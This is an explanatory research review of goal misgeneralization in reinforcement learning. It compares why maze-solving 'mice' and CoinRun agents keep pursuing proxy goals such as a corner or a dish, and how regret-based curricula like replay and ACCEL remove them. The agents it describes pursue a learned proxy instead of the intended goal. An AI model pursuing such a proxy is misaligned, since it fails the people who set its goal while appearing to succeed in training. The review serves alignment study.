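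The mouse could also detect distant cheese. Mini and colleagues found that the activity of 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through its network tracked the cheese's position. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

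"Go to the region, then look" is therefore a better description than "go to the corner", but it is still too simple. The mouse tends to head for the corner and also to approach cheese, especially when the cheese is near the mouse or the corner. In some mazes it went to neither. During training the cheese was always near the corner, so the two tendencies worked well together. The experiment shows that a location preference can survive when the cheese moves around a lot, but not that it survived repeated small penalties.

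### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues report another case in which pursuing a proxy reduced reward only slightly in training. Their agent moves around a grid, earning 1 for each apple and losing 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which give no reward but destroy a monster on contact. The agent does best by focusing on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

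Shah and colleagues trained one agent in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and then tested it in 200-step episodes. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. It did not ignore apples completely, so its behaviour fell between pursuing the intended goal and always preferring shields.

The agent had received reward for apples and never for shields, so its training contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. But always preferring shields lost the agent very little reward over 25 steps. An agent trained in 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step episodes.

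This is a clearer example of a proxy surviving because it lost the agent little reward. But longer episodes both made monster-free moments more common and increased the reward lost by wasting them, so we can't tell from the experiment which change helped.

### When the cheese moves rarely and not very far

In a variant of Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also restricted the cheese to the c by c block of squares in the top-left corner, but only in the rare disambiguating levels. They varied c and set α to 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 or 1 per cent. They tested the mice with the cheese anywhere in the maze.

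Domain randomization gave a low return for every c, but we can learn little from this about whether the position of the cheese in the rare levels matters. Mice trained by domain randomization had already failed at an α of 1 per cent when the rare levels placed the cheese anywhere, so a narrower region could hardly make them fail more clearly. There were also few mice, with three for each setting when α was 0.3 per cent and one for each setting otherwise.

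The regret-based methods selected the restricted levels more often, and in some cases the mice trained with them learned to fetch cheese from anywhere. Practice near the corner can therefore teach a mouse to seek cheese elsewhere, even though the training reward does not require it.

This makes Langosco and colleagues' mouse more puzzling, because it had plenty of practice with cheese near the corner. The two mice may have behaved differently because Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the cheese its own input channel, while Langosco and colleagues' mouse had to find it in an image. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes also had randomly scattered walls, which often leave several routes to the same square, so a mouse is less likely to commit to one branch. Neither study tested these possibilities.

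### Coins in the last fifth of the level

Placing the coin at random within a restricted region worked much better in CoinRun. When Shah and colleagues repeated that experiment, they also trained agents with the coin placed at random in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level. These agents then collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

The coin's horizontal position varied in steps of 10 per cent of the level's length, so with a range of 20 per cent it could be 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the way along. It was away from the end in about two thirds of the training levels. An agent that ran past the coin and never turned back would lose the whole reward for that level. If it missed half of the coins that were not at the end, it would lose a third of its average return. The proxy was penalized often and heavily, so "run right" should disappear under both the tolerance and the learning-signal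 explanations.

Neither the rarity of the levels nor the size of the total loss predicts that the agent should learn to collect coins in the first 80 per cent of the level. An agent that followed the rule "run to the last fifth, then look for the coin" would have lost nothing in training, and the same is true of the corresponding rule in the maze.

CoinRun's layout may explain why the agent succeeded anyway. Running right takes the agent past every possible coin position, and the screen scrolls with it, so a nearby coin looks much the same in the middle of the level as near the end. An agent that runs right and grabs any coin it comes close to would collect coins almost anywhere and pass the CoinRun test. A mouse following the same kind of rule, heading for the usual corner and taking the cheese if it is close, would fail the maze test because the route to the corner can turn away from the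 cheese long before the mouse gets near it.

If this is right, the CoinRun agent may have learned less about coins than its score suggests. Researchers could check by starting the agent in the middle of a level with the coin behind it. An agent that seeks coins should turn round, while one that runs right and grabs what it passes should keep running right.

Other differences in training could also matter. Shah and colleagues used about 100 million training levels and the V-MPO algorithm, whereas Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 levels and PPO. A fifth of a CoinRun level is also a larger share of the possible positions than a region five squares wide in the largest maze, which covers a fifth of each side but only 4 per cent of the area.

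The algorithm and the number of levels probably aren't the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents also improved greatly with only 2 per cent of coins placed at random. But those coins could be anywhere in the level, so the comparison is inconclusive.

### Holding the total loss fixed

A better experiment would vary α and L while keeping α × L constant. It would also allow the cheese to appear anywhere during training, so that a mouse could not succeed by searching one region.

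Cheese in the Corner could be adapted by paying less for cheese found away from the corner. The mouse would still earn nothing for an empty corner, so the intended goal would not change, but ignoring the cheese would cost less. Each episode should end when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the corner, because otherwise it could visit the corner and still collect the full reward later. Ignoring discounting and blocked paths, four suitable mixtures would be:

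| Share of disambiguating mazes (α) | Reward for cheese away from the corner | Average loss from corner-seeking | Disambiguating mazes among 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 16,000 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.01 | 80,000 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 320,000 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 800,000 |

The test would measure how often the mouse reaches the cheese before the corner, since the mouse's return would depend on the size of the reward.

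If a uniform tolerance ε determines the result, corner-seeking should be equally acceptable in all four mixtures, so it should not become less common down the table.

Dilution makes almost the same prediction. In the earlier one-parameter model, making the cheese worth L instead of 1 changes the disambiguating mazes' contribution to the gradient from αp(1 − p) to αLp(1 − p). Making these mazes 20 times as common and dividing their reward by 20 therefore leaves their contribution unchanged. The more common mazes would still give a steadier signal, because a batch of 256 would contain about 51 of them at an α of 20 per cent, compared with two or three at 1 per cent. Equal results in all four mixtures would be evidence that total loss matters, but wouldn't show whether it works through tolerance or through a weak gradient.

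The idea that the mouse learns whichever rule is simpler can lead to a different prediction. In the compression theory described earlier, each exception to the simple rule counts no matter how much reward the mouse loses, so the mouse should abandon the corner as α rises, even though the total loss stays the same. In reinforcement learning, however, a small reward also means a small correction, so the prediction may not hold.

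A second set of runs should hold α at 20 per cent and raise the reward for stray cheese from 0.05 to 1. Mice trained with the full reward should seek the cheese, since mice in the original experiment had largely recovered at around 10 per cent. If mice trained with a reward of 0.05 still sought the corner, frequent disambiguating levels would not be enough to remove a proxy that loses the agent little reward.

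PPO's bonus for unpredictable moves could outweigh a reward as small as 0.02, and a mouse that wandered because of the bonus might look as though it had no goal. Repeating the runs with a smaller bonus would show whether this had happened.

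## Does longer training remove the proxy?

The main maze runs stopped after 200 or 400 million steps, so a mouse that was still going to the dish at the end might have learned to go to the cheese with more training. Each of the three explanations implies something about what longer training would do, though they overlap a good deal.

If the proxy persists because training tolerates small losses, it should fade as training brings the mouse closer to the optimum. With γ at 0.999, each wasted step reduces the return by about 0.001. When α is 0.001, always going to the dish also reduces the return by at most 0.001 on average. A uniform tolerance therefore rules out dish-seeking only when the mouse wastes less than about one step per maze, or a tenth of a step when α is 0.0001. The constant learning rate and the exploration bonus may prevent training from ever getting that close, so the tolerance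 explanation could still be correct even if the proxy stopped fading.

If dilution is the problem, the total number of disambiguating mazes should matter. Mice that see them a tenth as often should need ten times as many training steps to lose the proxy, and extra practice in ambiguous mazes should not help.

A lack of successes, or an early preference for the dish, should produce a plateau, a long period in which the return hardly improves. In the one-parameter model described earlier, p is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese in a disambiguating maze. If p starts at 1 per cent, the rise to 2 per cent takes almost half of the time needed to reach 50 per cent, and the rise to 10 per cent takes 88 per cent of it. Getting from 50 to 90 per cent then takes only about an eighth as long as the rise from 1 to 50 per cent. A mouse tested during the plateau would seem stuck, even though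 it was going to recover.

In this model, the wait is inversely proportional to α, so mice that start with the same p recover after the same number of disambiguating mazes. A lack of successes therefore has the same implication as dilution, unless something else lowers p between disambiguating mazes. For example, practice in the common mazes might strengthen the mouse's preference for the dish.

### From 200 million to 1,500 million steps

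Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested longer training in Cheese on a Dish. They extended domain randomization from 200 million to 1,500 million steps, training three agents for each α, and extended regret-based training to 500 million steps. They measured the average return on disambiguating mazes every 100 million steps.

With α at 0.001, the mice trained by domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower values of α, further training helped less and less. Even after 1,500 million steps, these mice did worse than mice trained by most of the regret-based methods had done within 200 million.

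Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the overall benefit of longer training slight. They consider the recovery at 0.001 qualitatively consistent with Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε, the distance from the optimum. But the mice also trained on 7.5 times as many disambiguating mazes, so the recovery is equally consistent with dilution.

### Comparing mice that met similar numbers of disambiguating mazes

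Counting one maze for every 128 steps, as before, gives the approximate number of disambiguating mazes in each run:

| α | Training steps | Disambiguating mazes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 million | 15,600 | Mostly sought the cheese |
| 0.001 | 200 million | 1,560 | Still misgeneralized |
| 0.001 | 1,500 million | 11,700 | Had gradually stopped misgeneralizing |
| 0.0001 | 1,500 million | 1,170 | Still did worse than with most regret-based methods |

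The longest run at 0.0001 contained slightly fewer disambiguating mazes than the 200-million-step run at 0.001. If the two groups of mice had about the same return, the number of disambiguating mazes would seem to matter more than the number of steps. A higher return at 0.0001 would suggest that the extra optimization alone had helped, as the tolerance explanation implies. A much lower return would suggest that mice learn less from each disambiguating maze when a larger number of ambiguous mazes separates it from the next. Either competition from the common mazes or a preference for the dish that strengthens with practice could cause this.

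Both groups did badly, which fits the idea that the number of disambiguating mazes matters. But this is weak evidence, because mice that fail for different reasons can get similar scores.

The failure at 0.0001 needs no special explanation, because after 1,500 million steps the mice at that rate had met fewer disambiguating mazes than the mice at 0.001 had when they were still failing. If they need as many as the mice at 0.01 met in 200 million steps, they would have to train for 20,000 million steps. That would take about 67 hours on one graphics processor, since a run of 200 million steps took about 40 minutes.

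The diminishing returns are harder to explain by dilution alone. In the one-parameter model, learning speeds up until p reaches 50 per cent, so it should not slow down while the return is still low. One possible reason is that some mazes are easier than others. The mouse might quickly learn to take cheese that is much closer than the dish, then improve slowly where the dish is closer. Its preference for the dish may also have grown stronger. With only three mice for each α, it is hard to tell.

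The runs at 0.001 and 0.01 are more informative because both ended in recovery. The mice at 0.001 trained for 7.5 times as long as those at 0.01, but the two groups met similar numbers of disambiguating mazes (11,700 and 15,600). This again suggests that the number of disambiguating mazes matters.

But the values of α are too far apart to show precisely how the threshold depends on training length. The threshold was between 0.001 and 0.01 after 200 million steps, and between 0.0001 and 0.001 after 1,500 million. Dilution implies that it should have fallen by a factor of 7.5. The ranges are compatible with that, but also with a fall by a factor of 2 or 50.

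### Why the experiment is hard to interpret

Longer training with domain randomization gives the mouse more practice at finding short routes, which reduces its losses in ambiguous mazes, and also exposes it to more disambiguating mazes. Either effect could lead to recovery.

A better comparison would fix the number of disambiguating mazes and vary the number of ambiguous ones. For instance, both groups of mice could meet 8,000 disambiguating mazes, one over 100 million steps and the other over 1,000 million. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested mice at almost exactly these points, with α at 0.01 and 0.001, but did not make this comparison. One complication is that the group trained for longer would meet fewer disambiguating mazes before it had learned to seek the dish.

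The choice of world also matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training in the dish world, where domain randomization had already worked best. In Cheese in the Corner, mice still followed the proxy after about 16,000 disambiguating mazes, more than the dish-world mice saw in the longest run at 0.001. Evidently, no single number of disambiguating mazes removes a proxy in every world.

Cheese in the Corner would therefore be a harder test. Mice largely recovered there at an α of about 0.1, when they saw 156,000 disambiguating mazes in 200 million steps. At an α of 0.01, they would need 2 billion steps to see as many. If they still went to the corner after that, dilution alone could not explain it.

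### More steps without more exposure

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with small language models that separated the number of training steps from the number of examples. The models played a text game in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes fails by chance. Occasionally the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer. After two failures, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers first trained models on recorded games, varying how often the games showed this switch, then rewarded the models for getting out of the room.

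When the switch appeared in no more than 1 of every 232 relevant decisions in the recorded games, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning reduced the small probability of trying the hammer by a quarter to a half. But with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then spread the same 1,600 problems over four times as many training steps. Six of ten runs learned to switch, the same number as with the shorter training. This is better evidence than the longer maze runs that exposure matters more than the number of updates, although ten runs are too few to rule out a modest effect.

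In one study of 400 training runs, successful exposure mattered most. The runs used GRPO, so a group of attempts at a problem could teach the switch only if at least one attempt switched and won. When the number of such groups expected before training was about 10, the agent had a one-in-ten chance of learning the switch. The chance rose to even at 35 groups and nine in ten at 80.

If something similar holds for the mouse, a fair comparison may need to match the expected number of times the mouse reaches the cheese in disambiguating mazes, not just the number of those mazes. At a lower α, the mouse probably learns a stronger tendency to go to the dish before it has met many disambiguating mazes, so it would reach the cheese less often in the same number of them. Mice that had met equally many disambiguating mazes could then differ because some had reached the cheese fewer times.

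The experiment also showed that an established habit does not always prevent later learning. When the researchers continued 30 failed runs, 21 learned to switch. Nine of ten runs that started from the original model also learned to switch, but the researchers could not distinguish the difference from chance. When they split a fixed amount of training into eight fresh starts, only 3 of 10 models learned to switch in any of them, compared with 9 of 10 that trained without interruption. A run that appears stuck may therefore be making progress that a restart would lose.

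The language models could not tell at the start of a game whether the lock had changed, whereas the mouse can see at once that the cheese and the dish are apart. The models had also learned their habit in earlier training on recorded games. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not test PPO.

### Plateaus on the way to the cheese

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) observed plateaus directly in a simpler version of Cheese in the Corner. They removed the inner walls and trained mice with between 40 and 70 per cent of cheese positions chosen at random. They used the same type of network as in the original maze experiments, but a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE.

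The mice often learned in stages. They began by moving up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Many then learned to head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese when possible, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese. Each stage lasted a long time, and the changes between stages were fairly sudden. Some mice skipped the middle stage, especially when α was high and rewards lost little value with delay.

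A mouse in the middle stage never moves down or right, so it misses the cheese in about 70 per cent of the randomly generated levels. These make up 60 per cent of training levels, so the mouse fails in more than 40 per cent of all training levels. That is too many failures to count as nearly optimal under any reasonable tolerance, and the levels that penalize the policy are common. The plateau is therefore good evidence that a corner-seeking policy can persist for a while because it is easier to learn. PPO might leave the plateau sooner.

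Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure a policy's complexity by λ (lambda), which is lower when a larger region of the network's possible settings gives nearly the same regret. In 25 mice, λ averaged about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. For an idealized Bayesian learner that has seen n episodes, they prove that the preferred policy is approximately the one with the lowest value of

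n × regret + λ × log n

The regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple policy with higher regret can win at first but must eventually lose to a more complex policy with lower regret. If Δλ is the difference in complexity and ΔG the difference in regret, the change comes at a number of episodes n* that satisfies

n* / log n* = Δλ / ΔG

Applied to the mouse, ΔG is α × L, where L is the average loss from following the proxy in a disambiguating maze. The number of disambiguating mazes needed is therefore

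α × n* = (Δλ / L) × log n*

Suppose, for illustration, that Δλ / L is 250. The mouse would need about 3,200 disambiguating mazes when α is 0.01, 3,800 when it is 0.001 and 4,400 when it is 0.0001. Even an explanation based on simplicity can therefore imply that the number of disambiguating mazes mainly matters. Dilution implies almost the same thing, which limits how much we can learn from longer training alone.

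The theory does not establish how long a real mouse would take. Elliott and colleagues say that how their idealized learner relates to ordinary gradient-based training is still an open question, and they did not test rare disambiguating levels. A real plateau can also last much longer than the trade-off implies. In the small learning problems that Schaul and colleagues studied, agents with eight situations to learn went through several plateaus, each taking exponentially longer to escape than the last.

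## Does training more often on the same rare levels remove the proxy?

Longer training gives the mouse more practice in disambiguating mazes, but when α is 0.001 it still has to play 999 ambiguous mazes for each disambiguating one. A training program can instead store the mazes where the mouse does badly and reuse them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in all three worlds, and it removed the proxy in many cases where domain randomization had failed. It worked less well in Keys and Chests when the program had to estimate how badly the mouse was doing.

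### Regret and the worst mixture of levels

These methods select levels by regret. For a policy π in a level θ,

G(π; θ) = best possible return in θ − V(π; θ)

The best possible return in the earlier example was 0.98. In a disambiguating maze, the corner-seeker has a regret of 0.98, while the dawdler, which reaches the cheese ten steps late, has a regret of about 0.01. If walls enclose the cheese, every mouse has zero regret, because even the best policy earns nothing. Regret is therefore high only when the mouse could have done better, while return can also be low because the maze was impossible.

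For a mixture of levels M, let G(π; M) be the average regret. Minimax expected regret training looks for the policy that minimizes

max over all mixtures M of G(π; M)

It scores each policy by its regret on the mixture of levels where that regret is highest. That mixture can be a single level, because a policy's average regret over several levels is never higher than its regret on the worst of them.

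Dennis and colleagues turned this objective into a training method. A program called the adversary selects levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on them to raise its return. If the mouse ignores cheese away from the corner, the adversary should select mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Once the mouse fetches the cheese in those mazes, its regret there is low and the adversary moves on to others.

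### Why low worst-case regret rules out the proxy

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. They prove that its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible. The proof has four steps:

1. Some policy is optimal in every level, as in the argument about the perfect optimizer. Its regret is zero on every mixture, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero.
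2. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on every mixture.
3. The deployment levels form one of these mixtures, so the policy's average regret in deployment is at most ε.
4. Since a single policy can be optimal in every level, average regret equals the shortfall from the best possible average return. The policy therefore falls short by at most ε.

The argument uses neither α nor the proxy goal. When ε was 0.01 and α was 1 per cent, expected-return training allowed both the corner-seeker and the dawdler. With the same ε, minimax regret still allows the dawdler, whose regret never exceeds 0.01. It excludes the corner-seeker, because the adversary can choose disambiguating mazes every time, so α no longer reduces the corner-seeker's loss.

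Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. If a policy is within ε of the best average return on every possible mixture, its worst-case regret is at most ε. So a training method that protects against every change in the mixture has to find a policy with low worst-case regret, although another method might protect against one particular change without finding such a policy.

The theorem assumes a perfect adversary. If the adversary's mixture has up to δ less regret than the worst mixture, the bound on the loss in deployment becomes ε + δ. An adversary that never finds a disambiguating maze could miss a regret of 0.98, and the bound would then guarantee almost nothing about the mouse's performance. The method's success in practice therefore depends on how well the adversary searches.

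A bound on regret also limits only how far an agent falls short of the optimum. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that an agent can fall short and still be beneficial, so such a bound cannot distinguish a disappointing agent from a harmful one. The paper proposes comparing the agent with what would have happened without it. The distinction hardly matters for the mouse, which can do no worse than earn nothing. Where an agent could do real damage, ε would have to be small compared with that damage.

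### Training for the worst return fails

Selecting the levels where the agent earns the lowest return would include most disambiguating mazes, because a corner-seeker earns nothing in them. But it would also include mazes where the cheese is walled off and every policy earns nothing.

Since such mazes exist, every policy has the same worst-case return of zero, and the corner-seeker counts as optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. A policy can be optimal for worst-case return if, in every level, it earns at least as much as the best policy earns in the hardest level. Earning more than that in other levels does not improve its worst-case return.

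This explains why the mice that trained on their lowest-return mazes failed. About 80 per cent of the stored mazes were impossible for most values of α, and the proportion fell only to around half as α rose.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for a self-driving car. An adversary looking for the worst conditions could choose a snowstorm and a speed at which no driver could keep control. Every policy would then be equally good, and the car would never learn to drive in better weather.

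### Replaying and editing mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two regret-based algorithms. The simpler one is robust prioritized level replay, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021. It keeps a buffer of 4,096 mazes and alternates between two kinds of round:

- In about two thirds of rounds, the mouse plays new mazes from the training mixture. The program estimates its regret in each and stores the mazes with the highest regret. The mouse doesn't learn from these attempts.
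- In the other third, the mouse plays mazes from the buffer and PPO trains it on the results. The program then updates the regret estimates. It favours mazes with high regret, but also gives some weight to those it hasn't used recently.

A disambiguating maze can therefore stay in use until the mouse learns to solve it, whereas domain randomization uses it once and discards it.

The mice trained for the same number of steps under every method, but the methods differed in the amount of experience and computing time they used. Replay needed extra attempts to score new mazes. A run of 200 million training steps has about 6,100 rounds of learning, so replay adds about 12,200 rounds of scoring and examines roughly 3.1 million new mazes, compared with about 1.6 million for domain randomization. Regret-based runs took about 80 minutes, and domain randomization took 40.

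Replay can still be slow to find disambiguating mazes when they are rare. To fill half the buffer with them, it would have to examine about 200,000 new mazes when α is 0.01, which takes about a fifteenth of the run, and two million when α is 0.001, which takes about two thirds. Replay can help with fewer of them in the buffer, since it plays the highest-regret mazes most often, but the calculation shows why replay also becomes less effective as α falls.

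The other algorithm, ACCEL ("adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels"), which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds an editing step. After each round of learning, the program makes 12 small random changes to each maze it has just used, estimates the mouse's regret in the edited mazes, and stores those where regret is high.

In the main experiments, an edit to a Cheese in the Corner maze could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but could not move the cheese. ACCEL could therefore turn one disambiguating maze into many similar ones, but could not turn an ambiguous maze into a disambiguating one.

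### Exact and estimated regret

The program can easily measure the mouse's average return in a maze. To calculate the regret, it also needs the best possible return, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two ways of finding it.

The program computes the exact measure by solving the maze. In the cheese worlds, it calculates the length of the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting three keys and opening three chests. This works in small mazes with known rules but would rarely be possible in a more realistic environment.

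For the estimated measure, the program uses the highest return the mouse has ever had in that maze:

estimated regret = highest return so far − current average return

The estimate can be computed without knowing the maze, but it depends on the mouse having done well there at least once. If a mouse always goes to an empty corner, both terms and the estimated regret are zero, even though the exact regret may be 0.98. A single lucky success would reveal the problem, because the program stores the highest return.

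To see how strongly the estimate depends on luck, suppose that each attempt either succeeds and earns 1 or fails and earns nothing. Let p be the probability of success. If the program calculates both terms from the same n attempts, the average estimate is

1 − (1 − p)^n − p

When p is 0.01, the exact regret is 0.99, but ten attempts give an average estimate of about 0.09. More attempts bring the estimate closer to the exact value, unless p is zero, in which case the estimate stays at zero.

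### What replay achieved

Both algorithms generally selected disambiguating mazes more often than they occurred in the training mixture, except in Keys and Chests with estimated regret. The increase was usually enough to change what the mouse learned. In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization failed to avoid the proxy when α was 1 per cent, but every regret-based method avoided it, and some still did at lower values.

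Editing and exact regret each improved robustness. Replay with estimated regret was the least robust combination overall. ACCEL with exact regret avoided the proxy in all three worlds at every positive α tested, down to 0.00001. In the maps of individual mice in Cheese in the Corner, mice trained with better methods likewise fetched the cheese from more squares, though not from all of them.

The result at 0.00001 is remarkable because ACCEL started from so few disambiguating mazes. It generates new mazes in about as many rounds as it trains the mouse, so a run in a cheese world would examine about 1.6 million new mazes, and only about 16 would be disambiguating. In Cheese in the Corner, the edits never moved the cheese, so those mazes would provide at most about 16 cheese positions away from the corner. Training on many edited versions of these mazes was apparently enough to teach the mouse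 to look for cheese in other places too.

#### When edits can create disambiguating mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also varied what ACCEL's edits could do:

| What the edits could do | Result |
|---|---|
| Change walls and starting squares, but keep the type of maze | With exact regret, avoided the proxy at every positive α tested |
| Also reset the type of maze, making it disambiguating with probability α | Less robust |
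| Sometimes keep the type and sometimes reset it in the same way | In between |
| Change the type freely, regardless of α | Filled the buffer with disambiguating mazes even when α was 0 |

The second version can turn an ambiguous maze into a disambiguating one, but at a low α, editing a disambiguating maze nearly always makes it ambiguous. The version that keeps the type of maze does better because it can make many copies of a rare disambiguating maze.

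Only the version with unrestricted edits could prevent goal misgeneralization when α was zero. Its edits introduced mazes missing from the training mixture, such as ones with the cheese at a random position. This success therefore shows that an adversary can find and use disambiguating levels if it has some way of producing them, not that it can overcome a complete lack of them.

### How constant failure hides regret

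In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to estimate the best possible return. The disambiguating mazes contain only three chests, so a mouse is unlikely to get a high return there by chance.

An invented example shows how this could mislead the adversary. Suppose the mouse opens one chest in a disambiguating maze and earns 0.95 on every attempt, although the best possible return is 2.94. Its exact regret is 1.99, but its estimated regret is zero. In an ambiguous maze, where chests are plentiful, it averages 2.7 and has once earned 2.9, so its estimated regret is 0.2. The adversary will then choose the ambiguous maze, even though the mouse has much less to learn there.

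Editing can make the mistake worse, because ACCEL fills its buffer with variants of whichever mazes its estimates score highly, including mazes that only seem useful. Plain replay uses the same estimates but doesn't create variants, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest is why errors in the estimates affected it less. Domain randomization doesn't use the estimates, so it keeps supplying disambiguating mazes at the original rate.

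ACCEL succeeded in the same world when it used exact regret. So the mouse could learn to open chests without collecting too many keys, as long as the adversary selected the right mazes.

### Would learnability find the neglected mazes?

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that two common estimates of regret in a robot navigation task were poor guides to which levels the agent could still learn from. One of them, MaxMC, resembles the estimate used for the mouse, and it correlated slightly with the agent's success rate. As a result, training spent much of its time on levels the agent had already mastered.

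They proposed selecting levels by learnability instead:

learnability = p(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the agent gets something useful from an attempt, and 1 − p is how much it could still improve. The method repeatedly tests the agent on several thousand random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability. By default, half of each training batch comes from these levels and the rest from random ones. The method beat replay and ACCEL in several environments.

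Learnability would not solve the mouse's problem, however, because it is zero when the mouse always fails. It is also the same quantity as the estimated regret after two attempts in the simplified calculation above:

| Chance of success in the maze (p) | Exact regret (1 − p) | Average estimated regret after 10 attempts | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, although the cheese is reachable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
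| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A maze that a corner-seeking mouse solves once in a hundred attempts scores lower on learnability than one it solves nine times in ten, so selecting by learnability could exclude the mazes that would correct the mouse's goal. The random half of each batch would still include some disambiguating mazes, but only at the original rate.

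It makes sense to ignore levels the agent always fails, because many of them may be impossible. Rutherford and colleagues tested a score of 1 − p, which is close to exact regret if every level is solvable. It worked about as well as learnability when they included only solvable levels, but poorly when they also included impossible ones. The agent's failures alone don't show whether a level is impossible or merely neglected.

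Learnability has nevertheless become a popular choice. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), for example, adopts it because Rutherford and colleagues found weaknesses in the older estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied its effect on goal misgeneralization. Learnability could still help if the mouse succeeds in some disambiguating mazes early in training, before it has learned to go to the corner.

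#### Newer ways of selecting difficult levels

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) tested these scores in mazes where a locked door occasionally blocked the only route to the goal, so the agent had to fetch a key first. The mazes that required a key were rare and difficult, but the experiment did not involve a proxy goal.

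Replay with the two older regret estimates did very badly in the key mazes, and selecting by learnability also did poorly. Mead and colleagues got better results with a new estimate based on the agent's predictions of its return. This estimate is high when the agent reaches a promising position and then does worse than it could have from there. It can identify a difficult maze with fewer attempts than learnability requires.

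But the new estimate can give impossible mazes a high score, so Mead and colleagues set it to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. With this rule, the estimate would miss mazes where the mouse always goes to the corner. Even without the rule, the estimate might not help much if the mouse had never learned to expect a reward from distant cheese.

So and colleagues take a more direct approach in simulated safety tasks, where the agent has to avoid failure. Their method trains partly on conditions in which the agent has not yet succeeded and partly on conditions it used to handle but now handles badly. It also trains a classifier to predict in which conditions failure can be avoided. The classifier gives more weight to successes, because a failure doesn't prove that success was impossible. In difficult conditions, the method's policies remained safe in over 50 per cent more cases than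 those from the best existing method. This approach seems better suited to finding neglected disambiguating levels, but So and colleagues did not test it on proxy goals either.

### Conditions for the guarantee

Theorem 2 depends on the reward being correct in the levels that the adversary selects. A reward error matters more here than in domain randomization, where a mistake in one level out of a thousand has little effect on the average. If the reward in that level favours the wrong behaviour, an agent that behaves correctly will seem to have high regret, and the adversary may keep selecting the level until the agent learns the wrong behaviour.

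The adversary must also be able to produce every kind of level that matters in deployment. A designer needs a simulator or generator that can create the disambiguating levels, but doesn't have to label them or know the proxy in advance.

The last condition is that the policy can see which level it is in. The mouse sees the whole maze, but many agents have to act on partial information. Suppose two mazes look identical to an agent, but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent has only one try. Any policy will have a regret of at least 0.5 in one of them. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0.5, and a policy can achieve it while also missing the cheese half the time in mazes where the agent can see everything.

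Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker version of the theorem for such cases. The bound becomes ε + g, where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable regret in deployment. In the example, g is 0.5 if all the deployment mazes are fully visible, so the agent could still pursue the proxy in half of the attempts.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues found in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) that minimax regret training can also stop an agent from learning. Once the agent has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, the adversary keeps selecting levels where the agent can't improve, even if it could still improve on others. They refined the objective so that the agent keeps its worst-case guarantee while continuing to improve on the other levels. In their experiments, agents trained with the refined method kept learning after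 ordinary minimax regret training had stalled. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that such a refinement could restore protection against goal misgeneralization in partially visible environments, but they did not test it.

### Does this identify the cause?

Replay's success is good evidence that frequent training on disambiguating mazes can remove the proxy. It is much weaker evidence about why the proxy survived without that training, because replay changes several things at once.

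If the adversary raises the share of disambiguating mazes from 1 to 30 per cent, and a corner-seeker loses 0.8 in each of them, its average loss on the training mazes rises from 0.008 to 0.24. If 0.008 was within the tolerance, 0.24 probably isn't. But the disambiguating mazes also contribute 30 times as much to the gradient, so we would expect the same recovery if dilution were the cause. Replay also creates more exceptions to the simple rule "go to the corner", which could help the mouse learn a more complex rule.

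The number of dish channels made little difference to mice trained by regret-based methods, perhaps because replay gave them enough practice to overcome an initial preference for the dish. The result therefore doesn't show that the dish's prominence was unimportant.

The results with exact regret count against one strong version of the learning-signal explanation. Exact regret favours the mazes where the mouse fails most often, and so has the fewest successes to learn from. If corner-seeking mice never succeeded in those mazes, training on those mazes more often would not help. The mice did learn, so they must have succeeded sometimes.

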